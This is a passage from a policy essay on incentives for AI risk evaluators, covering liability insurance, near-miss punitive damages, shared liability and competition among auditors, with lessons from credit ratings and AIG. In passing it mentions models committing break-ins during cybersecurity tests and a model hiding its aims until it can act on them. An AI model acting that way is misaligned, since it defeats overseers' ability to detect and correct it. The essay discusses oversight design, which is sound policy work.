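Setting up an overseer with legal powers could take years. Until then, Brundage and colleagues want AI companies, donors, investors and insurers to fund public studies of audit quality, including whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. With such studies, an evaluator's reputation could be based on more than the absence of disasters.

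### Making an insurer pay for mistakes

Weil would require developers to carry liability insurance, so that accurate assessment depends on an insurer's money instead of an evaluator's reputation. The insurer would assess the risk itself or hire an evaluator to do so. It would lose money on claims if it underestimated the risk and lose the client if it overestimated it. It would also have a reason to keep monitoring the risk throughout the policy, and could refuse to continue cover until the developer fixed a problem. The government would set the minimum cover and check that the insurer could pay, but would not have to judge AI models.

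Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $2 billion of insured damage. The insurer should expect to pay $20 million a year. If an evaluator wrongly puts the chance at 0.1 per cent, the insurer will expect to pay only $2 million and undercharge by $18 million. The evaluator still depends on a paying client, but that client is the insurer, which loses money when the evaluator understates the risk.

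The incentive weakens when the damage exceeds the insurer's capital. Suppose a model also has a one-in-10,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but an insurer with $10 billion in capital can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is $1 million a year. The premium would reflect only a hundredth of this risk. Weil acknowledges that an insurer could not pay for such a disaster in full. He would require insurers to disclose their risk assessments, make them liable for false ones and keep public oversight of the risks that premiums do not reflect.

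He also wants courts to award punitive damages for near misses, meaning accidents that could have been far worse. The damages would be large enough to make the developer bear the cost of the catastrophe it had risked. If a careless practice produces 100 near misses for every $1 trillion catastrophe, awards of $10 billion per near miss would add up to the cost of the catastrophe. A large developer might be able to pay $10 billion, and a court would still exist to collect it. The punishment would come while s is 1, so it would not depend on what survived the disaster.

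A court would first have to estimate how close the accident had come to catastrophe, and evaluators struggle with much the same question. Developers would also have more reason to conceal accidents. Anthropic searched its own records to find the break-ins its models had committed during cybersecurity tests, and a company facing a $10 billion award might choose not to search. There may also be no near miss if a model hides its aims until it can act on them.

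Weil also suggests making every frontier developer pay a share of the damages from any catastrophe that one of them causes. The US Price-Anderson Act does something similar for nuclear power, since an accident at one reactor can lead to charges for every other licensed reactor. This would make more money available to pay claims and give developers a reason to care about their rivals' precautions. But if six developers could each pay $200 billion, the total of $1.2 trillion would be less than a tenth of the $16 trillion that Weil cites for COVID-19. Careful developers would also pay for a careless one, which would be a poor incentive unless they could influence its behavior.

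Weil suggests that the government could share the largest losses, as it does for terrorism. That would compensate more victims, but it would not by itself make a developer or insurer more careful.

Weil argues, in response to sceptics, that insurers could price a risk with almost no history, as they did when they insured satellites before there was any record of losses and nuclear reactors before any had melted down. They can charge more when the evidence is thin, which would reward developers for making their systems easier to assess. To keep up with the technology, policies would last a year and cover the whole company, and a major change, such as a frontier training run, would trigger a new assessment.

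The mortgage crisis offers a more serious objection. The insurer AIG sold protection against losses on AAA slices of CDOs. It had its own money at stake, but it misjudged the risk so badly that in September 2008 the Federal Reserve agreed to lend it up to $85 billion. AIG had collected premiums during the boom, much as the raters had collected fees, and faced the losses later. Weil concedes that bearing the risk is not enough and that insurers also need adequate capital. Capital requirements might have limited the damage at AIG, but whoever set them would have had to avoid underestimating the same risk.

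### Would more evaluators help?

Franken hoped his plan would give smaller rating agencies a chance. The big three issued about 91 per cent of structured finance ratings at the end of 2011. But competition can make ratings worse if issuers still choose the rater.

Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, studied Fitch's rise as a serious rival to Moody's and S&P in corporate bonds. They compared industries and years in which Fitch had a larger or smaller market share. Where its share was larger, Moody's and S&P gave higher grades, and those grades were a poorer guide to bond yields and defaults. Fitch did not enter industries at random, so other differences between them may explain part of the result.

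In the reputation condition, a new rival can raise g because a disappointed issuer can switch raters. It can also lower V because each rater expects a smaller share of future business. In the invented case of ordinary bonds, halving V would cut the expected loss from 4.86 to 2.43. If the gain also rose from 1 to 2.5, it would exceed that loss, and honesty would no longer be the more profitable choice.

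Egan-Jones, a rating agency paid by investors, seems to have improved S&P's ratings, but it did not compete with S&P for issuers' fees. Who pays a new agency may therefore matter more than how many competitors there are.

Brundage and colleagues want a larger pool of AI auditors, partly because the existing groups could not audit every frontier developer thoroughly. If developers choose their own auditors, a larger pool will make it easier for them to find a lenient one. If a fund or an insurer chooses, a larger pool will offer a wider range of methods and more replacements for auditors who do poor work. It would be safer to change who chooses the auditors before recruiting many more.

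### Ordinary and catastrophic risks

The table compares the repairs for an ordinary risk, such as a safeguard that often fails, and for a catastrophe too large for anyone to pay for.

| Repair | Effect on the reputation condition | Ordinary risk | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment and a common fund | Lower g | Useful, if somebody also checks the work | Useful, but give no reason to work hard |
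| Repeat tests and accuracy bonuses | Raise q, shorten T and reward accuracy | Strong, because others can measure the same thing | Limited to planted faults and the smaller claims behind a verdict |
| Inspection of evaluators | Raises q and λ, and acts while s is 1 | Strong | Can catch careless work, but not every wrong judgement |
| Mandatory insurance | Adds an insurer's direct loss | Strong, up to the insurer's capital | Weak |
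| Near-miss damages | Punish the developer while s is 1 | Little needed, since ordinary damages may be enough | Potentially strong, if near misses happen and come to light |
| More evaluators | Can raise g and lower V if developers choose | Harmful or helpful, depending on who chooses | The same |

For ordinary risks, a government would not need to adopt every repair. Insurance could work without a common fund if the insurer hired the evaluator, and repeat tests could expose a lenient report even if the developer had paid for the report.

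Evaluations of catastrophic risk need several of these repairs at once. Paying evaluators from a central fund would remove much of their reason to please developers, but they could still do shallow work without anyone noticing. With inspections alone, developers could still hire whichever evaluator wrote the mildest report that would pass. Gujarat combined the repairs by assigning auditors to factories, paying them centrally and checking their work. An AI scheme could do the same, using planted faults and repeated evaluations as checks instead of second readings at the factory. It would still have no way to penalise an evaluator that did careful work, passed every inspection and wrongly concluded that the risk was very low.
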